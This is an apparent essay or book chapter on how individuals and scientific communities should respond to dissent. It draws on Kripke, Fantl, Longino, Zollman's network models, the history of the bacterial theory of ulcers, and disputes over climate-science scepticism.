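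*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts Kripke's conclusion, at least for people who care only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. It describes a gravely ill woman, Bernadette, who has a cup of medicine in front of her that would cure any illness. In one sense she should drink it, even if she has no idea what it is. In the same sense, the driver should ignore Doug if her car really is in the car park. This is true, but it can't help the driver decide whether to answer the phone. The paper adds that someone who knows that she knows can follow the advice deliberately. But people who only think they know will feel just as entitled to follow it.

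### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) summarises his 2018 book, where he defends the similar conclusion that people sometimes should not be open-minded towards an argument. By open-minded he means at least willing to become less confident after spending time on the argument, when one finds every step compelling and can't see what is wrong with it.

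Fantl's case starts from the fact that people can know things despite arguments they can't answer. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. Most people who hear his arguments can't find the flaw, but they still know that things move. Fantl thinks people can also know some controversial things this way, such as that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. He adds that people should act on what they know, just as someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it. If Ruth knows that Oswald acted alone, she knows that any argument to the contrary is misleading, and she should not let it reduce her confidence.

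Fantl also thinks that amateurs can be safer from misleading arguments than experts. A review of his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that evidence counts for more when it is surprising, and an amateur should not be surprised when she can't find a flaw in an argument. Suppose Ruth and a historian are both 95% sure that Oswald acted alone, and neither can find a flaw in an argument that he had help. Ruth can't find a flaw in 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 60% of arguments for false ones. For the historian, the figures are 90% and 5%. Ruth should then be about 93% sure that Oswald acted alone, and the historian only about 51% sure.

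The calculation supports Fantl's claim that an amateur can keep her knowledge where an expert would lose it. It does not show that Ruth can ignore the argument completely, because it should still make her slightly less sure, as with the five heads.

The reviewer objects that amateurs usually keep their knowledge because they rely on experts. The logician Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true. Someone who can't fault his argument can still reject it, because she knows that most expert logicians do. The reviewer doubts that she would keep her knowledge if she had no idea what they thought. The reviewer also points out that inexperience affects how people judge the arguments on both sides. If Ruth finds most bad arguments about Oswald flawless, the arguments that first convinced her were probably not much better as evidence.

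This objection is serious when Ruth's belief rests on arguments she can't judge. Fantl's position is stronger for beliefs that don't rest on such arguments. He notes that nobody needs to be an expert in ethics to know that certain acts are horribly wrong, and a person can surely go on knowing this after losing an argument about it to a philosopher.

The reviewer then imagines an amateur and an expert who both know something and meet the same apparently flawless argument against it. The expert loses her knowledge, but the amateur keeps his, even though he can see that the expert has given up. The reviewer thinks this can't be right. Fantl's précis contains a good answer. An amateur who learns that an expert could not find a flaw has gained new evidence, and may lose his knowledge too. But then amateurs depend on experts having examined the argument, so somebody who understands the subject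 should listen to a dissenter, even if amateurs don't have to.

Another of the reviewer's objections resembles Kripke's reply to Harman. Fantl accepts that someone would lose her knowledge that George Washington was the first US president if she heard many historians testify on television that he was not. The reviewer objects that, on Fantl's view, she should have changed the channel before they spoke. The reviewer, who heard the term from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, calls this "ostrich epistemology".

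People could also use Fantl's principle to ignore arguments when they only think they know that they are right. Fantl replies that people can misapply any true principle of this kind. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true, although someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may kill somebody. But a sensible person checks the gun first, and one of the main ways to check whether one knows something is to look at the objections to it. Fantl's principle allows people to refuse to do that. Ruth and Colin would each say that they know about the temple, so each could use the principle to ignore the other.

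Still, Fantl is right that the common complaint "You can't tell me what's wrong with my argument" does not show that the other person should change her mind. Colin has to show that Ruth doesn't know what she claims to know, perhaps by asking where the village got the story.

### Talking with a closed mind

People can listen to a dissenter without being willing to agree with him. Fantl imagines spending his life studying Zeno's arguments without ever worrying that nothing moves. But Fantl thinks it is often wrong to engage this way when the aim is to change the dissenter's mind. A person who admits that nothing could change her own mind will probably put the dissenter on the defensive. If she hides this, she withholds something that might reasonably have made him refuse to talk to her, like an estate agent who doesn't mention that the sellers of a house are avowed Nazis.

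McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. Her example is a friend who loses a job, spends months at home on social media, and starts to repeat the claims of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret group of Satan-worshipping paedophiles. She would first try to understand what attracted the friend to these ideas. She thinks people can keep some opinions to themselves without deceiving anyone, as they often do with a friend who is angry or afraid for no good reason. Fantl agrees that this can work, but says it takes a kind of charisma that he lacks. He expects the friend to want point-by-point answers and to see anything less as evasion.

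They disagree mostly about how to persuade the friend, which is harder than giving someone a hearing. Ruth can honestly tell Colin that she will probably go on believing in the temple but would like to know why he doesn't. He may decide that the conversation isn't worth his time, but she has not deceived him. It may also be useful to anyone listening, even if neither speaker changes their mind.

McCormick also reports Fantl's view that a right to free speech requires only that nobody silence an opinion, so other people are free not to engage with it. Fantl also argues that people should not invite a speaker to a university if they know that what he will say is false and demeaning. An invitation gives a speaker a place and an audience as well as permission to speak. Withholding it does not silence him in Mill's sense if he can still speak elsewhere.

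### The pianist and the essayist

One man wrote an essay on why nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. (This music is built on a fixed ordering of all twelve notes, and has no familiar key to help a player remember it.) When the pianist Edward Steuermann said that he did play it from memory, the man called him a liar. He reasoned much as Kripke's argument recommends, using his essay's conclusion to dismiss the evidence against it instead of beginning to doubt the essay. His claim was false, so he did not know it, but he would no doubt have said that he did.

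What Steuermann owed the man who doubted him depends on whom Steuermann had to convince. His reputation may have been enough for onlookers, but not for the man, who had already rejected his word. Aijaz and colleagues point out that Steuermann's burden is still fairly light if there is a piano in the room and a twelve-tone piece that everybody knows. One performance is enough to refute the claim that nobody can play such music from memory.

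Onlookers may also need more than the performer's word. Suppose a concert promoter overhears the accusation while deciding whether to advertise a recital played from memory. She will lose money if he can't do it, so she might reasonably ask him to play, and he has a reason to do so even if he has given up on convincing his accuser.

Steuermann had already listened to the man and replied. Before taking the trouble to reply again, he could ask whether a performance would change the man's mind. If the man says it would only prove that a score was hidden somewhere, Steuermann can let him search the piano or end the discussion.

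### Earning a longer hearing

*In the space of reasonable doubt* (Vorms and Hahn, 2019) compares a conspiracy theorist with the juror played by Henry Fonda in *Twelve Angry Men*. The other jurors are ready to convict a young man of murder, but Fonda's character refuses. Like the conspiracy theorist, he rejects a plausible official account, looks for flaws in it and considers unlikely alternatives. Vorms and Hahn think that the stakes explain part of the difference between the two, since a man's life depends on the verdict, but that reasonable doubt involves more than a threshold of probability.

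Another difference is that the juror at first asks only for an hour of discussion before the jury sends someone to his death. The prosecution has treated the murder weapon as a very unusual knife, so when he puts an identical one on the table, bought in a shop near the accused's home, the other jurors can see the problem in seconds. He also offers to give in if the others all vote guilty in a secret ballot. A conspiracy theorist who sends people a four-hour video, and has an explanation ready for every objection, asks for much more of their time and gives them much less reason to spend it.

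A short first hearing can save a great deal of time. Suppose a hundred people write to the vicar to say that the accepted history of the village is wrong, and two of them are right. A full hearing takes three hours, so hearing everyone would take 300 hours. If he first spent five minutes on each letter, and this let through 80% of the people who are right and 10% of those who are wrong, he would expect to give about eleven people a full hearing. The whole process would take about 43 hours, and on average he would find 1.6 of the two people who are right.

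A dissenter therefore does best to offer evidence that is quick to check and that he would be unlikely to have if he were wrong. Colin could bring a photograph of the other half of the altar, which a museum acquired in the Roman town ten miles away. This would not prove that there was no temple under the church, but the council could look at it in a minute and would then have a good reason to hear the rest of his case. His confidence would be a poor reason, since mistaken people are often confident too. If he said that an expert had told him, it would help more if he gave the expert's name and telephone number.

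The possible harm from ignoring Colin also matters. If he says the tower is about to fall, and a surveyor could check in ten minutes, somebody should send for the surveyor even if Colin is very probably wrong. If he only wants the council to correct a date in the guidebook, the council can reasonably ask to see his evidence first.

Some people who are right can't show it quickly, because their case depends on a long argument or on records that take weeks to read. In five minutes, the vicar would miss a fifth of the people who are right, and they need to be able to take their letters to somebody else.

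## How a scientific community should treat dissent

A scientific community has many members, so a dissenter whom one scientist overlooks can write to another. The community can divide its attention, with a few scientists working on an unpopular theory while most ignore it.

This can be the best arrangement even if everybody thinks the unpopular theory is probably false. Suppose twenty laboratories are looking for a cure for a disease, and all of them think theory A about its cause is 80% likely to be true and theory B 20% likely. A laboratory that works from the true theory has a 20% chance of finding a cure, independently of the others, and one that works from the false theory has no chance. If each laboratory considers only its own prospects, it will choose A, which gives it a 16% chance of success instead of 4%. But if all twenty choose A, the chance that anybody finds a cure is 0.8 ×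 (1 − 0.8^20), or about 79%. If thirteen work on A and seven on B, that chance is about 91%.

Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambition can help scientists to spread out in this way, because there is less competition for credit on an unpopular theory. In this example, ambition helps only a little. If successful laboratories share the credit equally, a laboratory can expect about 4% of it whether it joins nineteen others on A or works alone on B. One laboratory might therefore choose B out of ambition, but a second would do better to stay with A. Somebody would have to set money aside to get seven laboratories working on B.

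The seven laboratories working on theory B don't have to believe it, and the other thirteen don't have to pay it any attention. So the community can owe an unpopular theory some work even though no individual scientist does. But it doesn't owe this to every theory. If B were only 1% likely, the best plan would be to put all twenty laboratories on A.

### Longino's norms

Work on an unpopular theory achieves little if nobody takes any notice of the results. Mill wanted dissenters to be free to speak, and the philosopher Helen Longino adds some requirements for the people who hear them. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that whether a community's conclusions deserve to be called knowledge depends partly on how its members criticise one another. She proposes four norms:

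- Venues: there are recognised places, such as journals and conferences, where people can present criticism.
- Uptake: the community does more than tolerate criticism, and its beliefs change over time in response to it.
- Public standards: critics and defenders can appeal to some shared standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: people weigh an argument on its merits, whatever the power or status of the person who makes it. The equality is "tempered" because some people know more about a subject than others.

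Uptake is the hardest of these norms to apply. Scientists need not accept every criticism, since many are mistaken. Longino's norm also describes a community over a long period, so it cannot settle whether scientists have done enough about one particular criticism. A reasonable test is whether somebody competent has addressed the critic's reason in a place where the critic and others can read the reply and respond to it. A reply that shows where the critic went wrong passes this test even if he is not persuaded, but a letter that only thanks him for his interest does not.

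Some criticisms need an experiment rather than a reply. If a critic makes a good case that a study did not rule out another explanation, restating the study's results does not answer the objection. But experiments cost money, so how soon the community should run one depends on how plausible the criticism is and how much would change if it were right.

### The bacterial theory of ulcers

The dispute over stomach ulcers is the usual example of scientists treating dissenters badly. In the early 1980s, most specialists thought that too much stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or the first part of the intestine. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) explains that they had good evidence for this. People with more acid were more likely to get ulcers, and drugs that reduced acid healed them. Doctors also believed that bacteria could not survive long in stomach acid.

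Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw bacteria in a stomach biopsy in June 1979. Warren (1999), in *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori*, recalls that his colleagues did not believe him until he used a stain that made the bacteria obvious. He then found them in nearly half the biopsies from the lower part of the stomach, always with inflammation. His colleagues began to report them too, though he doubts that any of them thought the bacteria mattered. Most people suggested that the bacteria arrived after the inflammation.

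Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor who needed a research project, joined Warren in 1981. They took biopsies from 100 patients, and *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984) reported bacteria in 58 of them. According to Thagard, those 58 included all 13 patients with ulcers in the first part of the intestine. Laboratory staff threw away the early cultures of the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, after two days because nothing had appeared. The bacteria grew only when one culture stayed in the incubator over a long Easter weekend.

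In 1983, Marshall and Warren each published a letter about the bacteria in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected the talk Marshall offered that year, although it accepted most others. *The Lancet* then held up their full paper for months, Warren says, because the editor could not find reviewers who believed it. Marshall had meanwhile spoken at a conference of bacteriologists in Brussels and impressed Martin Skirrow, a British authority on similar bacteria. Skirrow's laboratory ran its own small study and sent the results to the journal, which published the paper unaltered two weeks later, in June 1984.

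Bacteriologists quickly accepted that a new kind of bacteria lived in the stomach. Many gastroenterologists found it much harder to accept that the bacteria caused ulcers, a claim that contradicted what they believed and threatened a treatment that worked. It did not help that Marshall presented the idea with what Thagard calls "confidence amounting to brashness". But accepting the theory in 1984 would also have been a mistake. Marshall and Warren had found bacteria and ulcers in the same people, and they acknowledged that this kind of study could not prove that one caused the other.

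Marshall next tried to show that the bacteria could cause disease in a healthy stomach. He failed with pigs, so he swallowed a culture himself. A week later he was vomiting, and a biopsy found the bacteria and an inflamed stomach. He did not get an ulcer, so the experiment supported only part of the theory.

*Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues, 1988) provided the first strong evidence about ulcers. (The bacteria are now called *Helicobacter pylori*.) The researchers randomly assigned 100 infected patients with ulcers to eight weeks of either cimetidine, which reduces acid, or a bismuth compound, which can kill the bacteria. For the first ten days, each patient also took either an antibiotic or a placebo.

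| Treatment | Patients whose bacteria cleared |
|---|---|
| cimetidine and placebo | 0% |
| cimetidine and antibiotic | 5% |
| bismuth and placebo | 27% |
| bismuth and antibiotic | 70% |

Ulcers healed in 92% of cases where the bacteria cleared, compared with 61% where they persisted. Within a year, 21% of the healed ulcers in the first group had come back, compared with 84% in the second. These differences are large, but whose bacteria cleared was not random. Nearly all the patients whose bacteria cleared had taken bismuth, and critics replied that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, for example by affecting the stomach's layer of mucus. They added that bismuth darkens the stools, so patients could tell which drug they were taking.

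The objection was a good one, and Austrian researchers answered it well in 1993, when they published a trial of two antibiotics without any bismuth. According to Thagard, ulcers came back in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in 2% of those who also took the antibiotics.

In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked an independent panel to assess the evidence. The panel's statement, NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended antibiotics for every infected patient with an ulcer. The panel was more cautious about causation, which it called harder to establish, partly because most infected people never get an ulcer. The trade newspaper BioWorld reported that week that the panel had found that bacteria caused most ulcers, and noted that the data behind the panel's conclusions had "long been available".

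Even then, research papers took time to reflect the change. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses* describes a program that measures how strongly two terms are associated by how often papers mention them together. By this measure, ulcers became more strongly associated with bacterial infection than with psychological stress only in 2001. A dissenter who counted papers in the late 1990s could therefore have misjudged what specialists had concluded.

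### Hearing, testing and prescribing

Dare and Kingsbury argue that gastroenterologists put too heavy a burden of proof on the newcomers, pointing out that the NIH panel did not recommend antibiotics until six years after the 1988 trial. Kimball Atwood, the doctor whose defence of the gastroenterologists they quote, thinks that caution was reasonable because doctors already had a safe treatment that worked.

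Atwood expands on this in an article for Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises implausible medical claims. Drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. Killing the bacteria also turned out to require several drugs at once, so a doctor could not simply have tried one antibiotic to see if it helped.

Atwood's argument justifies a doctor who kept prescribing cimetidine in 1985, when nobody had published a trial, but it does not justify refusing to let Marshall speak or delaying a paper about what two people had seen through a microscope. Other doctors could have looked for the bacteria in their own patients.

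His argument also becomes weaker after 1988. The existing drugs healed ulcers well but did not stop them coming back, and clearing the bacteria seemed to help most with preventing recurrence. The objection about bismuth was a reason to doubt the theory, but a much weaker reason to withhold the treatment. If bismuth worked in some other way, patients who took it with an antibiotic could still benefit. A cautious doctor might have wanted more evidence than one trial of 100 patients, but probably not six more years of trials.

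Dare and Kingsbury grant that concern for safety may have justified some of the caution. The eleven years from the first letters to the NIH statement are also a poor measure of unfairness, because researchers spent much of that time running trials, following patients for a year or more and answering a reasonable objection.

John Lykoudis, an earlier dissenter, fared much worse. A Greek general practitioner, he decided in 1958 that ulcers were infectious and devised a pill containing three antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost complete success. Regulators refused to approve the pill, an American journal rejected his paper, and a medical committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in which fifty patients would take his pill and fifty the usual treatment. He said he could understand why officials would not approve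 the pill, but not why they would not test it. Officials refused again, and he died in 1980.

Lykoudis was right to distinguish approving the pill from testing it. His testimonials didn't justify approval, but a trial with a hundred patients would have been fairly cheap, and ulcers were common. Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but points out that he never saw or grew the bacteria, or gave anyone else direct evidence of them. At the time he would have looked much like Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who also relied on testimonials and asked for a trial. In the trial Gonzalez was given, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his regimen of enzymes and coffee enemas died much sooner, on average, than those who chose chemotherapy. The case for a trial is much weaker when patients have to give up a better treatment to take part.

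People who doubt the bacterial theory of ulcers are now the dissenters, as its supporters once were. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* proposes a theory that gives the mind a larger role. It acknowledges that it is not a systematic review and that it relies on many older publications. A journal was right to publish it if the argument is competent, and specialists who think it is wrong should say why. Doctors have no reason to stop prescribing antibiotics in the meantime.

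### Sharing results too quickly

Marshall and Warren struggled to get other people to see their results. Some philosophers have argued that a community can also go wrong because everyone sees the results too soon. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used a computer simulation to show that scientists can be more reliable as a group when they know less about one another's experiments.

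In rough outline, doctors in the model choose between an old treatment known to help 50% of patients and a new one that helps either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with different opinions about which figure is right. Those who think the new treatment is probably better try it on, say, 1,000 patients each and share the results with the doctors they are connected to. The others use the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one. Everyone who sees a result updates by Bayes' rule. If every doctor comes to think the new treatment is probably worse, nobody tries it again, and if they are wrong, the community never finds out.

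Suppose the new treatment is better, but one doctor is unlucky and it helps only 480 of her 1,000 patients. A result at least this bad happens about one time in ten. Her result is 0.85 times as likely if the treatment is better as if it is worse, so a doctor who was 52% sure that it was better drops to 48% and stops using it. If everyone sees the result, and nobody has a good result to offset it, every doctor who was less than about 54% sure will stop. If only two neighbours see it, the other doctors will keep using the treatment and will probably get better results.

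In simulations with ten doctors, the community settled on the better treatment about 89% of the time when every doctor saw all the results. This rose to 97% when the doctors were arranged in a ring and each shared results with only two neighbours. But the ring took longer to settle, and Zollman found a robust trade-off between speed and reliability. The delay also harms patients who receive the worse treatment while the doctors are still deciding.

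These numbers depend on how hard the question is. If the new treatment is better by only 0.1 percentage points, even a trial of 10,000 patients has about a 42% chance of falling below the old treatment's average. If the new treatment helped 55% of patients, a trial of 1,000 would fall below the old average less than once in a thousand times, and one unlucky doctor could hardly mislead anybody. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varies the settings and finds that the benefit of less contact often disappears. It calls reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. *Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a recent survey of this research, also concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

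Zollman's main historical example was earlier research on ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that did not show the bacteria. In 2010 Zollman argued that scientists gave up the bacterial theory too soon because so many of them read and believed Palmer's study.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined whether the bacterial theory of ulcers still had much support when Palmer published. They searched 162 English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Of these, 145 mentioned acid. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among other causes. So most researchers had lost interest in the bacterial theory before Palmer's paper. They describe several likely reasons for this.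 Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes and nobody could repeat their results, surgeons had found an operation that reduced acid, and many doctors had come to blame stress.

The search covered only one language and one decade, and Palmer may still have discouraged anyone thinking of looking again. But the search seriously weakens the best example of Zollman's effect. Radomski and colleagues also argue more generally that when more people read a mistaken study, more of them are in a position to notice the mistake. Two researchers had warned about the stain in 1940, and Palmer cited them. The doctors in Zollman's model can't notice such mistakes, because they see only how many patients recovered, not how anyone did the experiment.

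A community can keep a minority at work without hiding results from anyone by funding the work, as in the example of the twenty laboratories, and by not punishing people who disagree. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) studies a similar model in which people also want to do what their neighbours do. Its results vary, but on the whole the pressure to conform makes scientific communities less successful. That fits Warren's experience better than Zollman's model does, because his colleagues' problem was a belief that made them unwilling to look, not too much information about the bacteria.

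### Dissent about climate change

Marshall and Warren wanted specialists to examine their evidence and ran new trials when people doubted it. Other dissenters seem mainly to want to delay a decision. Historians have documented how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies paid for research and publicity that made settled questions look open.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner considered when such dissent harms science itself in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to inquiry if it meets all of these conditions:

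- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences for people.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research is less tolerant of risks to producers than of risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

A safety study can raise a false alarm, which costs an industry money, or miss a real danger, which harms the public. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt discussed studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen. Some of the industry's researchers tested it on a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This made a false alarm less likely but also made the study likely to miss real harm, which shifted risk from the companies to the public.

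Some dissent about climate change has the same features. The hypothesis is that people are warming the climate dangerously by burning fossil fuels. Suppose that the world warms by 0.2°C per decade, and that random variation moves each year's temperature up or down by about 0.1°C. A researcher who reports warming only when it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level will miss it in more than half of ten-year periods, but almost never in twenty-year periods. If he insists on ten years, he protects energy companies from false alarms but leaves everyone else exposed to the warming he fails to detect.

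Biddle and Leuschner describe two ways in which dissent about climate science can harm inquiry. Scientists have to spend time answering a stream of objections from which they learn nothing. Personal attacks can also make them afraid to study certain subjects, or to state their conclusions as strongly as the evidence allows. The intimidation is surely harmful, but it gives no reason to restrict objections. A threatening letter would be just as wrong if its author were right about the climate. The remedy is to protect scientists from threats.

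The time spent answering dissent depends partly on the quality of the objections. Objections are easy to make because, as Vorms and Hahn note, someone can undermine climate science without offering a theory of his own. A critic who only doubts the accepted explanation doesn't have to offer a rival theory, but he does have to give a reason for his doubt. If he says that the Sun caused the recent warming, he has made a claim of his own, and he should explain why the upper atmosphere has cooled while the air near the ground has warmed, since a brighter Sun would be expected to warm both.

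### Whether anyone can apply the criteria

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject attempts to separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. They argue that the proposed criteria are unreliable and that applying them may silence or discourage critics whom science needs. Scientists often disagree about which standards a study should meet, and dissenters are sometimes criticising the standards themselves. People also disagree about which consequences are severe.

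Marshall and Warren's ulcer studies did not favour an industry's interests over the public's, so Biddle and Leuschner's conditions correctly give no reason to call their dissent harmful. But the conditions do not cover Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, because Wakefield exaggerated a product's dangers instead of playing them down. This does not contradict Biddle and Leuschner, who claim only that meeting their conditions is enough to make dissent harmful. However, a journal could not rely on the conditions to identify all harmful dissent.

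A more worrying case is dissent that looks harmful but turns out to be useful. In the 1990s John Christy and Roy Spencer, who doubted that warming would be a serious problem, published satellite measurements that showed little warming of the lower atmosphere. Other scientists then found that the calculations had ignored the satellites' gradual loss of height, and later found a mistake in the correction for the time of day. Once these errors were corrected, the satellite measurements agreed much better with thermometers on the ground. If an editor had rejected the measurements as harmful, climate scientists would have been left with a worse satellite record and an unanswered objection.

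Strictly, the conditions might not apply to Christy and Spencer, because an honest mistake need not violate an established standard. But during the dispute, other scientists could easily have persuaded themselves that this one did, because the people who judge whether research violates the standards are usually those whose conclusions it challenges.

Boaz Miller proposes in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) that dissent is inappropriate if it came from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, and demands an amount of evidence outside the range that scientists normally accept. The first condition is an improvement in some cases, because investigators can find out from documents whether a company paid for a study and suppressed the results it disliked, without first deciding who is right about the climate. The other two conditions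 require someone to decide what is just and how much evidence is normal, so de Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection still applies to them.

A busy scientist can use the criteria to choose which of fifty objections to answer first, and a mistake does little harm if somebody else answers the others. If a journal uses them to refuse papers, a mistake can keep the objection from everyone. Matthew Coates simulated something like this in *Does It Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?* (2024), using a model similar to Zollman's. Hiding dissenting evidence usually made the community less likely to reach the truth, even when one of its members was deliberately producing biased results. When communities did reach the truth, hiding the evidence helped them get there sooner, which could matter in a pandemic. This is only a model, but it supports judging papers by their methods rather than by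 the harm their conclusions might do.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather work on why people distrust scientists and on the values that divide people over policy. This is good advice, since two people can agree about how much the sea will rise and disagree about who should pay for the sea wall, and refuting a climate dissenter will not settle that disagreement. But a campaign of misleading studies can also make people distrust scientists, so somebody still has to answer the studies.

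### Objections that have already been answered

An objection that has already been answered may not deserve a second answer. In 1991, critics had a good point when they said that bismuth might explain the 1988 results. After the Austrian trial answered that objection, anyone who repeated it without finding fault with the trial was ignoring the answer.

Dissenters sometimes demand too much evidence, and it is reasonable to tell them so. In 1995, a year after the NIH statement, John Graham objected that nobody had satisfied Koch's postulates for ulcers. Bacteriologists use these tests to show that a microbe causes a disease, and one test is to produce the disease by infecting a healthy animal or person. Thagard replies that passing the tests is convincing evidence, but that a microbe can cause a disease without passing them all. Robert Koch could not give cholera to animals, but was still convinced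 that a bacterium caused it. Curing a disease by killing the microbe is also good evidence that the microbe causes it. To maintain his objection, Graham would have needed to explain why cures were not enough in this case.

Longino's norm of uptake seems to favour the community here, because it has responded and the critic has not. Many philosophers have concluded that dissenters must also take up criticism if they want people to keep engaging with them. Intemann and de Melo-Martín criticise this requirement in *Are There Limits to Scientists' Obligations to Seek and Engage Dissenters?* (2014). A dissenter who repeats himself may be ignoring the answer or may have read it and found it inadequate, and each side will tend to think the other has failed to listen.

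It can be hard to tell whether a dissenter has made a new objection or repeated an old one, but what he says often makes it clear. Consider the claim that global warming stopped in 1998. Climate scientists answered that 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, so a trend that starts there is misleading. Later years were much hotter. A scientist can send this answer to somebody who just repeats the claim, but somebody who argues that scientists have exaggerated the effect of El Niño, and shows how, has made a new objection.

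Answering a dissenter with an old reply is compatible with Dare and Kingsbury's view that both sides bear the same burden of proof, because the dissenter can also point to old work that supports him.

Zollman's model suggests another reason not to treat repetition as evidence. The unlucky trial in which 480 of 1,000 patients recovered should lower a doctor's confidence in the new treatment from 60% to about 56%. If she hears about the trial from five colleagues and mistakes it for five trials, her confidence will fall to about 40% and she will stop using the treatment. A community that publishes every objection therefore needs to identify which objections rest on the same data.

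Biddle and Leuschner explain why endless repetition can be harmful, since each answer takes time from research. But an objection is not harmful merely because someone has answered it before. A student who has just heard about 1998 may ask an old question sincerely, and a short answer will help her more than a remark about people who spread doubt. Scientists can post that answer once where anyone can find it, with links to the evidence. If a critic finds a mistake in it, scientists should correct it, even if the critic has been wrong many times before.
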